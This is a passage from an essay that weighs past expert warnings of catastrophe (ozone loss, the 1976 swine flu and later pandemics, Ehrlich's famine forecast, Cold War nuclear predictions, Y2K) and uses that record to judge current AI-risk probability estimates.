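| 1979 | National Academy of Sciences | 16.5% | Jacobs |
| 1981 | World Meteorological Organization | 5–9% | Johnston and colleagues |
| 1984 | National Academy of Sciences | 2–4% | Johnston and colleagues |
| 1985 | International assessment | 5–9% | Johnston and colleagues |

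Johnston and colleagues attribute most of the swings to laboratories repeatedly remeasuring reaction speeds and modelers adding reactions they had overlooked. Nobody had found a fault in the basic mechanism, but the fall to 2–4% strongly affected opinion. The Los Angeles Times' *Studies Renew Anxiety About Fading Ozone* (1986) describes CFCs as having become a "non-issue" by then, and Rowland complained that the industry "jumped all over those low numbers". The low totals also hid larger changes at different altitudes. In one calculation by Donald Wuebbles of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, an overall loss of 2% combined a 30% loss of ozone in the upper stratosphere with a 10% gain lower down. Wuebbles also called it "silly" to assume constant emissions when production had grown by about 10% in each of the previous three years.

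Sources disagree even about the original estimate. Molina and Rowland's first published account gave no percentage for the ozone loss. Rowland later recalled that their calculations showed 10% or more, the Los Angeles Times put their prediction at 20% to 30%, and Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), a skeptical history, put it at 7% to 13% over a century. Scientists seem to have lowered their estimate a lot by 1985 if we start from the newspaper's figure, but hardly at all if we start from the magazine's.

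Manufacturers also pointed to the ozone record. In a 1981 industry paper held by UNEP, the United Nations Environment Programme, three statistical groups, one at DuPont, estimated that total ozone had risen by 0.8% to 1.7% over the 1970s, with margins of error of 1.2 to 2 percentage points. This was a fair point but weak evidence, because nearly all the models implied a loss of only about half a percent by 1986, too small to detect against natural variation. Both sides therefore expected a roughly flat record, so in the terms of the previous section, the observation had a likelihood ratio not far from 1.

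By June 1985 the industry had put almost $17 million into research projects. In *Effect of Chlorofluorocarbons on the Atmosphere*, Block, Magid and Ward (1985) set out the industry's position. It held that the theory warranted serious concern, but that a decision needed convincing measurements and there was time to make them without significant risk to the public.

### The Antarctic surprise

A month earlier, Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey had published measurements from Halley Bay, where the Survey had recorded ozone since 1956. In the 1960s, October averages had been between 300 and 320 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone overhead. In 1984 the average was below 200. More than a third of the springtime ozone had disappeared, over a region where modelers expected very slow change.

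Farman writes that the result surprised everyone, including its authors. Scientists had expected the effect of CFCs to appear first in the tropics, at heights of 30 to 50 km, but the Antarctic loss was in the lower stratosphere. NASA's satellite had recorded the low values too, but its software had flagged them as suspect. Donald Heath, who ran one of the satellite instruments, told the Los Angeles Times that his team had thought the instrument was faulty until they found the British paper. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* notes that before 1974 nobody had realized an ozone hole was even possible, and that its discovery came from research done for another purpose.

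Scientists proposed three kinds of explanation: a change in the movement of Antarctic air, a change in natural nitrogen chemistry, and chlorine from CFCs. Some suggested that a colder stratosphere had caused the loss, but decades of balloon records showed that August and September temperatures in the early 1980s were within the normal range. The air was unusually cold only from October, after the ozone had gone, as expected when there is less ozone to absorb sunlight and warm the air.

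The models lacked reactions that take place on ice. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is locked up in two fairly harmless compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. In the Antarctic winter the air gets cold enough for thin clouds to form, and on their surfaces the two compounds react:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The nitric acid stays in the cloud and the chlorine gas escapes. When the sun returns in spring, it splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone through a cycle that, unlike the 1974 one, doesn't need free oxygen atoms. Those atoms are scarce in the polar lower stratosphere, so the 1974 cycle could not have done the damage there.

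Chemists had come close to finding this. The industry's program had funded exploratory experiments that tested the same reaction on walls coated in sulfuric acid and found it too slow to matter. Block and colleagues also list a 1984 project that planned to use large chambers to minimize interference from reactions on the walls. That same year, Rowland's colleague Sato found that the reaction ran very fast in ordinary laboratory vessels. Experiments published in 1987 showed that it ran fast on ice.

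The most direct test came from a high-flying research plane based in Punta Arenas, Chile. In August 1987 it entered the mass of cold air over Antarctica and found very high levels of chlorine monoxide (ClO), the compound that chlorine forms when it attacks ozone. Almost no ozone had been lost yet, because the sun had returned only a few days earlier. By 16 September, about two-thirds of the ozone at the plane's altitude was gone. Along the uneven edge of the cold air, ozone levels fell almost exactly as chlorine monoxide levels rose. Theories based on moving air or natural nitrogen would not have predicted this pattern.

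Molina and Rowland were right about the cause and direction of the change, but they and everyone who refined their estimates were wrong about where the worst loss would occur, how large it would be and how soon it would come. The estimates understated the danger, and in the early 1980s the official estimate of ozone loss was falling while Antarctic ozone was already disappearing. According to Rowland, the October average at Halley Bay for 1989 to 1999 was 53% below that for 1956 to 1966. The skeptics were right that the models were unreliable, but wrong to treat this as a reason to wait, because an incomplete model can understate a danger as easily as overstate it. One case cannot show which error is more common.

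### Why governments acted on ozone

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, the day of the decisive flight, without waiting for the aircraft data. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later called the treaty a precautionary step, taken before proof. Farman disagreed, because he thought the ozone hole had appeared before the negotiators acted. In his account, the spray-can bans of the late 1970s were the only clear case of precaution in the story.

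In September 1986, the CFC manufacturer DuPont issued a statement explaining why it no longer favored waiting. It had thought that depletion would be gradual and that research would produce answers fairly soon. It now concluded that an adequate understanding would take many more years, while CFC production was growing again and nobody could name a safe rate of growth. The company still saw no immediate hazard from current emissions, but it supported a limit on worldwide emissions. A case for waiting depends on how quickly research will settle the matter, and critics of a warning seldom estimate how long that will take.

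Acting was also cheaper than it might have been, because DuPont had identified possible substitutes by 1980 and thought it could introduce them within about five years if regulation gave it a reason to. Governments later tightened the treaty into a ban, so nobody will observe the full loss that Molina and Rowland projected for a world that kept using CFCs. GDRC carries a later scientific summary that gives an expected peak loss of about 3% to 6% outside the polar regions with the treaty in force. Those figures resemble some of the early estimates but can't confirm them, because they describe a different future. Molina and Rowland never gave a probability. They claimed that ozone would fall by a certain amount if emissions continued, and left others to judge whether that was true.

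### Swine flu in 1976

Pandemic experts have had a more mixed record. In February 1976 a flu virus of a kind that normally infects pigs killed a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and made about a dozen others seriously ill. Blood tests suggested that it had infected some 230 men. Virologists thought it resembled the virus of 1918, which killed perhaps 50 million people worldwide, and few people under 50 had antibodies to the Fort Dix virus. Outsiders could check these facts, but not whether the virus would spread beyond the base.

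Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu researcher, wrote in the *New York Times* that month that pandemics had come every 11 years, in 1946, 1957 and 1968, and urged officials to plan for the next. David Sencer, who directed the Center for Disease Control, saw a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu in the coming winter. He recommended vaccinating the whole country, reasoning that the government could tolerate wasted money better than avoidable deaths. Sencer gave no probability, but within days the possibility had become a forecast when the health secretary, David Mathews, told the White House budget office that projections showed the virus killing one million Americans in 1976.

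President Gerald Ford announced the campaign on 24 March and asked Congress for $135 million. Russell Alexander, a member of the panel that advised the Center on vaccines, preferred to make the vaccine and store it until the virus appeared somewhere else. Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine, supported the campaign at first but later agreed with Alexander. The World Health Organization (WHO) and most other governments chose to watch for the virus.

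Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people, about a fifth of the population. The virus did not spread beyond Fort Dix, and there was no pandemic. But doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is usually temporary but sometimes fatal, in vaccinated people. Officials stopped the campaign on 16 December. Investigators later counted 532 recently vaccinated people with the syndrome, of whom about 30 died, and estimated the extra risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations.

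The failed forecast does not by itself make the preparations a mistake. Suppose a pandemic would have killed a million Americans and vaccination would have saved half of them. Even at a 1% chance, the expected saving would have been 5,000 lives for $135 million, or $27,000 per life. But Alexander's plan would have kept most of that benefit and avoided nearly all the harm. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, the review that the next health secretary commissioned, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg similarly criticized officials for treating making the vaccine and injecting it as a single decision, and for not settling in advance what evidence would make them reconsider. By summer, there were no new cases anywhere and a pandemic that winter was much less likely than it had seemed in March, but the plan had not changed.

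### Bird flu and the pandemic of 2009

Attention later moved to H5N1, a bird flu virus that had spread through poultry in Asia and killed about half the people with confirmed infections. In September 2005 David Nabarro, who had just become the United Nations coordinator for the disease, said that a flu pandemic could kill between 5 million and 150 million people. The WHO promptly distanced itself from the figure and offered 2 million to 7.4 million. The ranges differed because of their assumptions about severity. The WHO assumed a pandemic like those of 1957 and 1968, while the top of Nabarro's range was well above the toll of 1918. Neither range accounted for how likely a pandemic was.

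Robert Webster, one of the best-known specialists in bird flu, told ABC News in March 2006 that there were about even odds of the H5N1 virus gaining the ability to pass from person to person, but he set no deadline. In late 2005, Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues had asked experts a more precise question, whether H5N1 would spread efficiently between people within three years. The median answer was 15% among medical experts and 60% among experts from other fields. The virus did not spread that way in those three years. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a 15% forecast therefore scores 0.02 and a 60% forecast scores 0.36. The medical experts did better as a group, but this single outcome was only about twice as likely under a 15% forecast as under a 60% one.

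By the end of 2019 the WHO had counted 861 confirmed human cases of H5N1 and 455 deaths. Critics had called the alarm hype from the start, and for that virus over those years they were right. They could also argue that the fatality rate was biased upward, because mild infections seldom reach a laboratory. The experts could answer that each human infection gave the virus another chance to adapt, so years without a pandemic did not prove it harmless.

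When a flu pandemic did arrive, in April 2009, the virus was a different one, from a different animal and continent. It was a new H1N1 strain that came from pigs, and doctors first identified it in Mexico and California. In August, President Barack Obama's science advisers described a plausible scenario in which 30,000 to 90,000 Americans would die. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later estimated that about 12,500 had died. A 2012 study led by Fatimah Dawood estimated about 284,000 deaths worldwide in the first year, which is within the range for ordinary seasonal flu, although most of the dead were under 65.

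Members of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused the WHO of exaggerating the threat. The *BMJ*, a medical journal, reported that some scientists who had helped write the WHO's pandemic guidance had taken money from makers of flu drugs. Those payments are a good reason to examine the scientists' advice more closely, but they don't cast doubt on the pandemic itself, which laboratories in many countries had confirmed. The experts had correctly predicted that a new flu virus would spread round the world, though they were wrong about its source and severity.

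### The warnings before COVID-19

Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016, and warnings about a faster-spreading disease became frequent. Bill Gates told a TED audience in 2015 that if anything killed over 10 million people in the next few decades, it was most likely to be a highly infectious virus. That year, Vineet Menachery, Ralph Baric and colleagues showed in the laboratory that a bat coronavirus related to SARS could infect human airway cells. The WHO put coronaviruses on its list of priority diseases, and in 2018 it added "Disease X", a placeholder for a disease nobody had yet identified.

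The WHO and the World Bank had meanwhile set up the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel of politicians and health experts. Its first report, in September 2019, warned of a "very real threat" that a fast-moving respiratory disease would kill 50 million to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. A 2006 study led by Christopher Murray had estimated almost the same death toll, 51 million to 81 million, by applying death rates from the 1918 flu pandemic to the modern population. The board's figure was a severe past case adjusted to the present, and the board did not give a probability or a year for it.

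Chinese authorities reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. The WHO later estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 14.9 million deaths above the normal level in 2020 and 2021. The world economy shrank by about 3% in 2020. The warnings had correctly described a respiratory virus, probably a coronavirus or a flu virus, for which most governments would be unprepared. They were less reliable about which governments would be unprepared. The Global Health Security Index, which specialists published in October 2019, rated the United States and Britain the two best prepared countries, and both later suffered heavy losses. Scientists still dispute whether the virus reached people from an animal or from a laboratory, so it is unclear whether the warnings about wildlife identified the right route.

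### A rate rather than a date

The board deserves no special credit for the timing of its report, which appeared about three months before a pandemic began. Its job was to publish a warning every year, and it knew nothing of the new virus. It would have written much the same report if 2020 had been going to be a quiet year. The report therefore gave a reader in September 2019 no reason to raise their estimate for 2020 in particular. By the same reasoning, a quiet year after a similar report would not have counted against the board.

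Such warnings make more sense as claims about how often pandemics happen. New flu viruses caused pandemics in 1889, 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, which is five in the 130 years from 1889 to 2018. If pandemics arrive independently at a constant average rate r, the chance of at least one in t years is

1 − e^(−rt)

The table applies this to all five pandemics and then to the only one, in 1918, that killed tens of millions.

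| Period | Any flu pandemic | One on the scale of 1918 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4% | 0.8% |
| 10 years | 32% | 7% |
| 30 years | 68% | 21% |

Anyone with a list of past pandemics can produce these figures, so a listener does not have to take them on trust. The figures are rough, because with only five events the data are compatible with a ten-year chance anywhere from about 12% to 59%. The list also omits a mild pandemic in 1977, and travel, farming and medicine have all changed since 1889. Experts can adjust the figures using other knowledge, such as which viruses are circulating in animals.

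The formula also explains why Kilbourne's 11-year interval misled people. When events come at random, three can easily be evenly spaced by chance, and no pandemic is ever "due". At the historical rate, a gap as long as the one from 1968 to 2009 would occur about one time in five. A forecast in 1976 that another pandemic was likely within a few decades would have been right, but the record came nowhere near supporting a forecast that one was likely that winter. The Fort Dix virus did justify raising the estimate above the 4% for an ordinary year. How far to raise it was a matter of judgment, and that judgment was the part of the warning that failed.

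Past frequencies are much less useful for estimating the risk of disasters larger than any on the list. Forecasting researchers often define a global catastrophe as one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, or about 780 million people at the start of 2020. COVID-19 killed about 0.2% in its first two years, and the 1918 flu killed about 3%. The last disease that may have passed the threshold was the Black Death in the fourteenth century. But 130 years without such a catastrophe can't rule out a substantial risk. If the chance of one were 10% in every decade, 13 decades would still pass without one about a quarter of the time. Neither ozone loss nor any of these pandemics threatened human extinction, so their records can't be used to test forecasts of extinction.

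## Predictions of doom that failed

People who dismiss AI insiders' warnings often point to earlier experts who wrongly expected catastrophe. Familiar examples are the mass famines forecast for the 1970s, nuclear war between the superpowers, and the Y2K computer bug. Critics choose these cases because the predictions failed, so the cases can't show how often warnings fail. The ozone and pandemic cases can't show this either. The failed predictions do show how confident the experts were, though their original wording often differs from the version people repeat.

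### Famine in the 1970s

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist known for his work on butterflies, published *The Population Bomb* in May 1968. According to The Conversation, it sold more than 2 million copies, and Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than 20 times. The book's opening, reprinted in Fifth Estate's *Earth Read-Out* (1969), declared the battle to feed humanity over and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs" begun then. Smithsonian Magazine quotes his next claim, that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate". Ehrlich gave no probability, but his wording left almost no room for doubt.

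In 1968 the world's population was growing by about 2% a year, a rate at which it doubles in about 35 years, and Ehrlich did not believe that farmers could keep up. India had just had two failed monsoons and was living partly on American wheat, so this was not a foolish view at the time.

Famines in the 1970s killed a few million people, chiefly in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, which was at most a few percent of the deaths Ehrlich had forecast. The world death rate fell from about 13 per 1,000 people a year in the late 1960s to about 11 a decade later. Between 1961 and 1990 the world's average cereal harvest per hectare doubled, from about 1.4 to 2.8 tonnes, while its population grew by about three-quarters. India's wheat crop rose from 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, largely because farmers had planted new short-stemmed varieties that the agronomist Norman Borlaug had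 bred in Mexico.

EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published* describes Ehrlich's method as projecting trends from "constant, unmodified behavior". The same method correctly implied that China would have more than a billion people by 2000. It works fairly well for population over a few decades, because most future parents are already alive. Food supply depends far more on what people do when they see a shortage coming, and Ehrlich left that out. He also missed a change in family size. The population growth rate peaked around the time his book came out, and the doubling he expected in 35 years took about 43.

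Ehrlich revised the forecast only slightly. Later editions predicted famines in the 1970s and 1980s instead of just the 1970s. In 1990 he and his wife Anne, who had helped write the original, argued that at least 200 million people had died of hunger and related diseases since 1968. Hunger does contribute to a great many deaths, especially of children, but it did so before 1968 too, and Ehrlich had forecast a rise in the death rate.

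Forty years after *The Population Bomb* was published, in a passage that the Environment & Society Portal reproduces, the Ehrlichs wrote that the book was still useful "despite its flaws" and had helped to start a worldwide debate. They conceded that they had underestimated the world's resilience, but defended the book's most lurid passages as scenarios, which the text had said would not come true as written. That defense is fair for the scenarios but doesn't cover the opening passage, which Ehrlich presented as a prediction. The book also can't be credited with preventing the famines, because Borlaug began his work in Mexico in 1944 and India imported his seed in bulk in 1966, both before the book was published.

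### The wager with Julian Simon

The economist Julian Simon held that shortages raise prices, which leads people to find new supplies and substitutes, so resources become cheaper in the long run. In 1980 he offered to bet on it. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less. The terms favored Ehrlich a little, because a price can rise without limit but cannot fall below zero.

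The world's population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, and all five metals became cheaper in real terms. In October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07, which means the basket had lost about 58% of its value.

The result of the bet depended a good deal on its starting date. Metal prices were high in 1980, after a decade of oil shocks and inflation. A deep recession followed, and in 1985 the cartel that had been propping up the price of tin collapsed. Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later tested the same bet over ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. Simon's defenders reply that commodity prices have tended to fall over much longer periods, but the bet covered only ten years.

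So the wager is weaker evidence against Ehrlich than its fame suggests. It also tested metal prices rather than famine, because the two men could agree on prices that anyone can look up. A shortage of tungsten doesn't cause famine, so Ehrlich could have won the money in a decade without one. The death rate and the harvests are the evidence that counts against his 1968 forecast, and they would count against it even if Simon had lost.

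### Nuclear war within ten years

C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a physicist, also warned of famine in 1968, but much more carefully than Ehrlich. Time (1968) quotes him as saying that the world "may" be moving towards it, "perhaps in ten years". Eight years earlier he had spoken much less cautiously about nuclear weapons, and people remember that statement instead.

The political scientist John Mueller, who has collected such statements for decades, reports in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (2018) that in 1960 Snow called the explosion of several nuclear bombs within a decade a "certainty". The longer quotation in Mueller's *The Rise of War Aversion and the Retreat from Doomsday* shows that this certainty applied only if governments did not accept a restriction on nuclear arms. Snow said that there would then be no agreement on tests, the arms race would speed up and other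 countries would join it. China and several other states would have bombs within six years, and some bombs would go off within ten.

Snow made a statistical argument that if enough states built enough weapons, some would explode through accident, folly or madness. He was right that China would soon have the bomb, which it first tested in October 1964. But in August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground, so Snow's defenders can say that the condition for his forecast no longer held. His critics can answer that the treaty did not limit weapons, and that the Soviet stockpile grew about sevenfold in the 1960s without any of its weapons exploding by accident or in an attack.

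His argument also depended on the chance that any given weapon would explode in a given year, which he had no way of knowing. He assumed in effect that this chance would stay the same. In January 1961, weeks after he spoke, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer who reviewed the accident later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. During the 1960s engineers fitted weapons with coded locks and made them much less likely to detonate in a crash. In crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, the conventional explosives in several bombs blew up and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

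Mueller's *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), published ten days after Coxon's resignation, compares several of these forecasts with current warnings about AI. The essay leaves out Snow. The table draws on all three of Mueller's works.

| Speaker | Year | What would happen | When | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Grew, American diplomat | 1945 | war with the Soviet Union | no date | none |
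| Bertrand Russell, philosopher | 1951 | human extinction, barbarism or a world government | by 2000 | unless something "quite unforeseeable" occurred |
| C. P. Snow | 1960 | some nuclear bombs go off | within ten years | no agreement to restrict nuclear arms |
| Herman Kahn, nuclear strategist | 1961 | a cataclysm | by 2000, perhaps by 1965 | no more serious thought about strategy |
| Hans Morgenthau, political scientist | 1979 | strategic nuclear war | no date, but the system could not survive "for long" | none |
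| Jonathan Schell, writer | 1982 | extinction, or the abolition of nuclear weapons | "soon" | none |

Morgenthau made the boldest claim on the list. He thought the international system was too unstable to last and that nothing could be done to prevent a nuclear war. He died the following year without revising this view. He left out the possibility that the rivalry itself would end, as it did within about a decade, when the Soviet Union gave up eastern Europe and then broke apart. Russell and Schell made a related mistake. Each listed a few possible futures but omitted the one that happened, in which the rivals kept their weapons and did not use them. Kahn changed his mind about the future in general and was a well-known optimist by the 1970s. Schell kept arguing for abolishing nuclear weapons until he died in 2014.

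Confident reassurances also failed. Mueller's older collection also includes David Starr Jordan, an American university president, who wrote in 1913 that the great war threatening Europe would never come. The journalist Henry Noel Brailsford believed in 1914 that the six great powers would not fight one another again. Later that year, after the war had started, the economist John Maynard Keynes told his friend David Garnett he was quite certain that it could not last much more than a year, but it lasted more than four. Garnett believed him and said he would not enlist because the fighting would be over before he could take part.

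### What surviving the Cold War shows

Mueller draws a simple conclusion from the nuclear record: either we are the luckiest people in history or the experts overstated the risk. Nina Tannenwald replied in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs* that there have been enough near misses to demonstrate the danger. Four are well documented:

- On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one account the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.
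- On 9 November 1979 a training program running on American warning computers showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack. Officers checked with the radar stations and found nothing.
- On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had misled the sensors.
- On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile from a submarine, and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the case used to order a nuclear strike.

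How much the four incidents show depends on how close each came to nuclear war, and the people involved disagreed about that. President Kennedy, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen, put the odds of war in the missile crisis at between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, sat through the same meetings and thought the risk had been small. If each of the four incidents had a 5% chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of getting through all four was 81%. If each had a 25% chance, it was 32%. A critic can fairly say that each incident also shows the safeguards working.

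Mueller's main argument is that Soviet leaders never seriously considered attacking the West, because they had learned from the Second World War how destructive a major war is. He cites the historian Vojtech Mastny, who examined Soviet bloc records and found that the bloc's war plans all assumed NATO would attack first. This is good evidence against Morgenthau and Grew, who expected the rivalry to end in war. It is weaker evidence against Snow, whose mechanism did not require anyone to want a war. A leader might have fired back because he believed the other side had already launched its missiles.

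The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb in 1949, 77 years ago. As with a safe decade for AI, going that long without a nuclear war is strong evidence against the highest estimates of the risk but very little evidence against moderate ones. The table shows how likely 77 years without a nuclear war would be if the risk were the same every year.

| Risk each year | Chance of war within ten years | Chance of 77 years without one |
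|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 93% |
| 1% | 10% | 46% |
| 3% | 26% | 10% |
| 10% | 65% | 0.03% |
| 26% | 95% | about 1 in 10 billion |

The last row roughly corresponds to near certainty within ten years, and if the risk had been that high, our survival would indeed have taken extraordinary luck. At 1% a year, our chance of surviving would have been about one in two. Survival is only about twice as likely at a yearly risk of 0.1% as at 1%. The risk surely varied, and much of it probably fell in a few weeks of crisis, but that doesn't make survival good evidence that the risk was low.

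Some philosophers would give past survival even less weight as evidence, because extinction leaves no one to look back, so every observer sees a past in which humanity survived. Others dispute this reasoning. Even if it is sound, the argument matters less for nuclear war than for extinction, since most versions of a Cold War exchange would have left many people alive to record it.

### The year 2000 computer fault

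Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s saved expensive computer memory by storing years as two digits. A program could correctly calculate that someone born in 1965 turned 34 in 1999 by subtracting 65 from 99. In 2000, it would subtract 65 from 00 and get −65. The programmers expected their successors to replace the software long before then, but much of it stayed in use.

The warning about the Year 2000 computer problem came from insiders. In 1993 Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer consultant, described the fault in "Doomsday 2000", an article in the trade magazine *Computerworld*, and he spent the following years urging companies to repair their systems. In February 1999 the United States Senate's committee on the problem called it a "worldwide collective crisis" in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Forecasts of the consequences varied greatly. Edward Yardeni, chief economist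 at Deutsche Bank's American securities business, gave one of the few explicit probabilities, a 70% chance of a worldwide recession.

American organizations spent about $100 billion on the Y2K problem, including $8.5 billion by the federal government, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Slate gives estimates of $300 billion to $500 billion worldwide. Very little happened on January 1, 2000. The committee listed late Medicare payments, double billing by some credit card companies, trouble with emergency telephone lines in several places, a degraded spy satellite system and an outage at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange. Some uncorrected faults did real harm. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and sent more than 150 of them wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

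Yardeni conceded his error once 2000 began quietly. By the spring of 1999, de Jager was already saying that programmers had done enough to avert the disaster, and he booked a transatlantic flight for New Year's Eve. He had always warned about what would happen if nobody did the repairs, so he could lower his estimate as programmers did them.

The United States had few serious Y2K problems, but that doesn't show whether the money was necessary, because good repairs and a false alarm would have led to the same result. Italy, Russia and South Korea are a better test. They started late and spent far less, and they had few serious problems either. The economist John Quiggin later cited these countries, and the many small businesses that had done almost nothing, as evidence that most of the expensive work was unnecessary.

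The Senate committee found the result abroad "somewhat surprising" and offered several explanations. Forecasters had known little about how far other countries depended on computers. Countries that started late learned from those that had gone first, and did more work in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realized. Multinational companies had pushed their host countries to prepare. Some organizations set their clocks back, which only postponed the repair. Many also kept quiet about failures. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents to the official international center, though reliable news services had found incidents in many of them. Deseret News reported that Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, said many people abroad "were simply embarrassed".

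These explanations weaken the comparison but don't invalidate it. An organization might hide a wrong invoice out of embarrassment, but everyone would have noticed a national power failure. The calm abroad is therefore strong evidence against the forecasts of collapse, but much weaker evidence against the claim that unrepaired billing and payroll systems would have caused months of expensive trouble.

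The clearest evidence that Y2K warnings were exaggerated comes from tests done before 2000. Many of the worst scenarios depended on failures of embedded chips, the small processors inside pumps, valves and power stations. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2% to 3% of these chips would fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 found a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Repairs can't explain the difference, because the tests showed that hardly any of the chips had the fault to begin with. The insiders understood their own software far better than the equipment other people had built around it.

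The committee still judged the spending justified, given what anyone could have known in 1998, though it was also judging its own work. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reported that Representative Stephen Horn argued that companies had also spent heavily and that their boards would not have permitted waste, which he considered independent proof. This proof is weak because the companies were relying on the same forecasts as the government. The financial regulator had also reminded them that its antifraud rules covered what they disclosed about their readiness, and executives risked far less by overspending than by doing nothing. According to Slate, no public, private or academic body had checked afterward whether the money was well spent.

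### Warnings that prevent their own fulfillment

A warning can look false because people acted on it and removed the danger. Anyone whose forecast fails can claim this, so the claim needs evidence beyond the good outcome. One test is whether the harm occurred where nobody acted. In 1976, swine flu did not spread in countries that had vaccinated no one, so the American vaccination campaign was not what prevented a pandemic. Another test is whether people found the predicted fault before the deadline. Programmers preparing for Y2K found it in payroll software but mostly not in embedded chips.

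It also matters whether the forecaster said the disaster could be prevented. Ehrlich said that hundreds of millions would starve whatever crash programs people began, and Morgenthau did not believe that anything could prevent the war. If prevention worked, they were also wrong to rule it out. Snow, Kahn and de Jager said what would happen if people failed to act, and in each case people did at least part of what the forecaster had asked for.

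Mueller's 2026 essay treats the nuclear forecasts as false alarms, yet it also endorses a *New York Times* editorial's claim that human society "can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". If restraint is the reason nuclear war did not happen, then the danger was real, and warnings may have helped persuade people to restrain it. Mueller's 2018 essay accepts something close to this, saying that a healthy appreciation of the dangers improved strategy and safety practices, but that the fear then went much too far.

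### Near certainty and 10%

Most estimates from AI insiders lie between about 5% and 25%. Mueller noticed the difference from Morgenthau and called today's alarmists "more cagey". He wrote that if everyone is still here in ten years, the alarmists will be free to say they were 90% right. He has a point about accountability, since a safe decade does little to discredit a forecast of 10%. But the failure of older, far more confident forecasts doesn't discredit it either.

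If all six people in the table of nuclear predictions had given their catastrophe a 10% chance, and the events had been unrelated, there would have been about a 53% chance that none of them happened, so the actual record would be unremarkable. If all six had said 95%, the chance of such a record would have been about 1 in 64 million. The real forecasts mostly concerned one rivalry, so they don't amount to six separate tests. Even so, the record is easily consistent with 10% estimates but very hard to reconcile with near certainty. Hubinger's minimum for AI, more than 10% within a decade, works out at about 1% a year, and at that rate 77 years could easily pass without a disaster.

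The failed predictions can still be a reason to lower a modest estimate if the person giving it made the same mistake as Ehrlich and Snow, who projected a danger forward and assumed that people's response to it wouldn't change. An insider who gives 10% may have made this mistake, and if so the estimate should be lower. Christiano's 15% already allows for efforts at prevention, so lowering it for this reason would count them twice. Hendrycks's 2023 estimate of more than 80% is much closer to the older forecasts. It leaves less than a 20% chance that developers and governments will prevent a catastrophe or that the danger was smaller than he thought, which are the two ways the earlier predictions failed.

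## How often past warnings were right, and which features told them apart

Estimating how often warnings prove right requires a list of cases chosen without regard to how they ended. Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, used a list that came close to this in a 2004 book, which J. W. Anderson reviewed in Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. Mazur took 31 American controversies over the health risks of technology from a list that another researcher, Edward Lawless, had published in 1977. The controversies dated from 1948 to 1971, so scientists had had at least a generation to find out who was right.

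Mazur judged 18 of the alarms valid and 13 mistaken, a success rate of 58%, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 74%. Lawless had listed only alarms that became public controversies, which leaves out warnings that nobody reported. "Valid" means only that the threat to health was real, so a valid warning could still have badly misjudged the size of the harm. The 58% figure contradicts the common belief that alarms about technology are nearly always false, but it is a poor starting point for estimating the chance of human extinction.

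### What Mazur's true warnings had in common

The best clue to whether a warning was true was its source. Alarms that reached the press as ordinary research by scientists at recognized institutions were true more than twice as often as alarms from government officials or citizen advocates. If the rates were, say, 80% and 40%, the odds that a warning was true would be 4 to 1 for the scientists and 2 to 3 for the others, a sixfold difference.

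Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared when the news wasn't already full of other health scares. Warnings that journalists or campaigners had worked hard to promote were true about as often as those that got routine coverage.

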